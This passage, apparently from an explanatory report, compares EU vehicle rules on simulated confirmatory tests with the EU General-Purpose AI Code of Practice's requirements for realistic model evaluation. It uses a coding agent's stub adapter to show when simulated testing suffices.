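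How strictly authorities will apply the rules depends partly on a guidance document, which could be adopted in March 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on confirmatory tests, which assessors use to check the claims in a safety case. Under this proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could run the tests in simulation if the tests stayed within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. A simulated test can confirm that the manufacturer reported its results correctly. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, an error in it will affect both sets of results, so at least some confirmatory tests should use the real vehicle.

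### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with the same problem for AI models. The code is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. It asks them to match the expected context of use when they evaluate a model, for example by giving it an equivalent scaffold or tools. It also asks them to draw out the model's abilities as skilfully as people who want to misuse it could. These two requests correspond to claims about deployed behaviour and claims about capability ceilings, respectively.

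The code starts from how closely a test resembles real use, while the vehicle rules start from a measured error. The coding agent's stub adapter looks like the real one to the model, so a developer could argue that it is an equivalent tool. That may be right for a claim about which requests the model makes. For a claim about how often the product deletes the wrong folder, the developer needs the real adapter, or enough paired trials to measure the errors that don't appear with the stub.
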